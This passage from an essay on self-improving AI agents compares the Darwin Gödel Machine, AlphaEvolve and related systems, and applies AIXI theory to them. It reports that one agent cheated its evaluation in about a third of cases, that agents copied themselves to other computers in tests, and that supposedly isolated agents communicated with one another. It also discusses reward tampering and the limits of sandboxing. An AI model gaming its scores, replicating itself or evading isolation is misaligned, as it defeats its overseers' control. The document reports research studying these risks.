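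Researchers made many of the changes to the outer loop. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by the performance of whole branches of descendants. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) bases each self-edit on comparisons across tasks and family lines instead of one agent's recent failure. In both cases, people redesigned the search and the machine ran within it. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) found that few systems for robots change their own improvement process. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives an example of a coding agent that revises the procedure for changing its own rules, but its results are judged by the same external criteria before and after the revision.

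### AlphaEvolve and the computers that train its models

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a coding agent that improves programs. Gemini language models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each new version, and the better versions become material for further changes. The user typically provides the evaluator, as *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes. AlphaEvolve resembles the DGM's outer loop, but it normally improves other programs rather than its own code.

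Some of those programs helped to train Gemini. AlphaEvolve sped up one important calculation in Gemini's design by 23%, which cut the model's training time by 1%. The calculation must therefore have taken only about a twentieth of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved about 5%. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources on average, and it removed unnecessary parts from a circuit in an upcoming AI chip. By May 2026, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the system had become a regular tool for designing the next generation of these chips. In two days it found better rules for managing a computer's fast temporary memory, work that had previously taken people months.

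In AIXI's terms, AlphaEvolve improves its environment, which then helps produce a better successor. Speeding up a calculation doesn't change AlphaEvolve's own weights or search procedure. It benefits later, when Google trains a new Gemini model and uses it in AlphaEvolve. This is a small case of Good's feedback process, in which a company decides what to optimise, checks the results and pays for the training. Lu adds that a cheaper training procedure doesn't by itself show that the later model can solve kinds of problems that earlier ones couldn't.

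| System | Trained model | Code around the model | Outer loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SELFWRITE | Changes | Fixed | Fixed |
| MASS | Changes | Written plans change; tools stay fixed | The judge changes; the schedule stays fixed |
| MetaRSI | Changes | Changes | Scheduling changes; the final evaluator stays fixed |
| AIDE² | Fixed | Changes | Fixed, apart from the repaired scoring script |
| Hyperagents | Fixed | Changes, including the part that proposes changes | Fixed in the main experiments |
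| DGM | Fixed | Changes | Fixed |
| AlphaEvolve | Fixed during a run, though its results speed up the training of later models | Fixed | Fixed |

### Copies and isolation

Several groups have tested whether AI agents could copy themselves without help. In *RepliBench* (2025), Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models on 86 tasks that represent parts of the process. *RepliBench* concluded that the models were not yet a credible threat, but succeeded at many of the parts and were improving rapidly. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, explained that failing these tasks is evidence that a model can't copy itself, but passing them all wouldn't prove that it can.

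That conclusion is now out of date. Live in the Future's *AI Self-Replication Jumped from 6% to 81% in One Year* reports later tests by Palisade Research in which agents copied themselves to other computers. The leading models' success rate rose from 6% to 81% within twelve months, though it might be considerably lower on computers with better defenses than those tested.

Isolation has also been less reliable than its designers intended. An investigation by the evaluation group METR and Redwood Research found that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another. Greenblatt (2026) summarised the investigation in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

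### What carries over from the theory of AIXI

AIXItl is the closest theoretical relative of the DGM. Both use a fixed procedure to choose among programs, so whether the decision rule changes depends on what counts as the agent. A coding agent that has rewritten its harness may respond differently to the same task, so its own rule has changed, but the DGM as a whole still picks parents and tests offspring by the rule its designers wrote.

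AIXItl lists every candidate before it starts and admits only those proven never to overestimate their own performance. In the DGM, existing candidates write new ones, and tests on a sample of coding tasks replace the proof. Testing avoids the problem that Löb's theorem raises for agents that must prove their successors trustworthy, but it admits bad changes that happen to score well. In AIDE², a bad rewrite with a lucky score would become the starting point for every later rewrite. The DGM limits this damage by keeping an archive of earlier agents to which it can return.

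The archive also deals with a version of the anvil problem. A coding agent may destroy its own editing tools without understanding that this will end its ability to improve. The outer loop then discards the broken agent and continues with another. This works even if the agent has no concept of its own death, as long as it can't reach the archive. AIXI's private work tape is out of reach by definition, but engineers have to protect a real archive by setting its permissions correctly.

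The theorems about self-modification are harder to apply. They use the way an agent values its future to predict whether it will protect its goals, and these systems have no explicit formula for expected future reward. A DGM agent adds a feature because it was instructed to, not because it compared its expected lifetime reward with and without the feature. The theorems therefore don't show whether such an agent would protect its present goals. A language model might have acquired a tendency to do so in training, but experiments would have to test for that.

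Hibbard's self-modelling agent is a better match for these systems, since it judges upgrades by the results that followed earlier ones. The hyperagents developed a log that similarly uses past results, subtracting the average of five older scores from the average of the five most recent. These systems also have limited computation, as Hibbard's agent does, so AIDE² benefited from shorter prompts. Shortening prompts would not help AIXI, which has unlimited computation.

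The concern about reward tampering applies to working self-improving systems in a weaker form. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument is about an agent that plans to control its reward. An outer loop can favour cheating without any such plan, by keeping whatever scores well. AIDE² scores its agents on hidden data to prevent this, but its final agent still cheated in about a third of cases in the separate test.

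These agents run commands, edit files and read long documents, so their channels are much wider than the yes-or-no channel that Hutter's mathematics allows. Their designers restrict them mostly through permissions, such as a sealed workspace without internet access, rather than by limiting the number of bits. The argument about short messages still applies. When the researchers gave the existing Claude 3.7 Sonnet the DGM's finished harness, its score roughly tripled, even though the harness code is tiny compared with a model's weights.

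BoMAI's safety argument doesn't carry over, because it depends on an agent that provably counts only the rewards it receives before the door opens. A sealed workspace can restrict what a language model does, but it doesn't make the model indifferent to the outside world. A system can also affect that world without any motive to do so, as AlphaEvolve did when people used its programs in Google's data centres.
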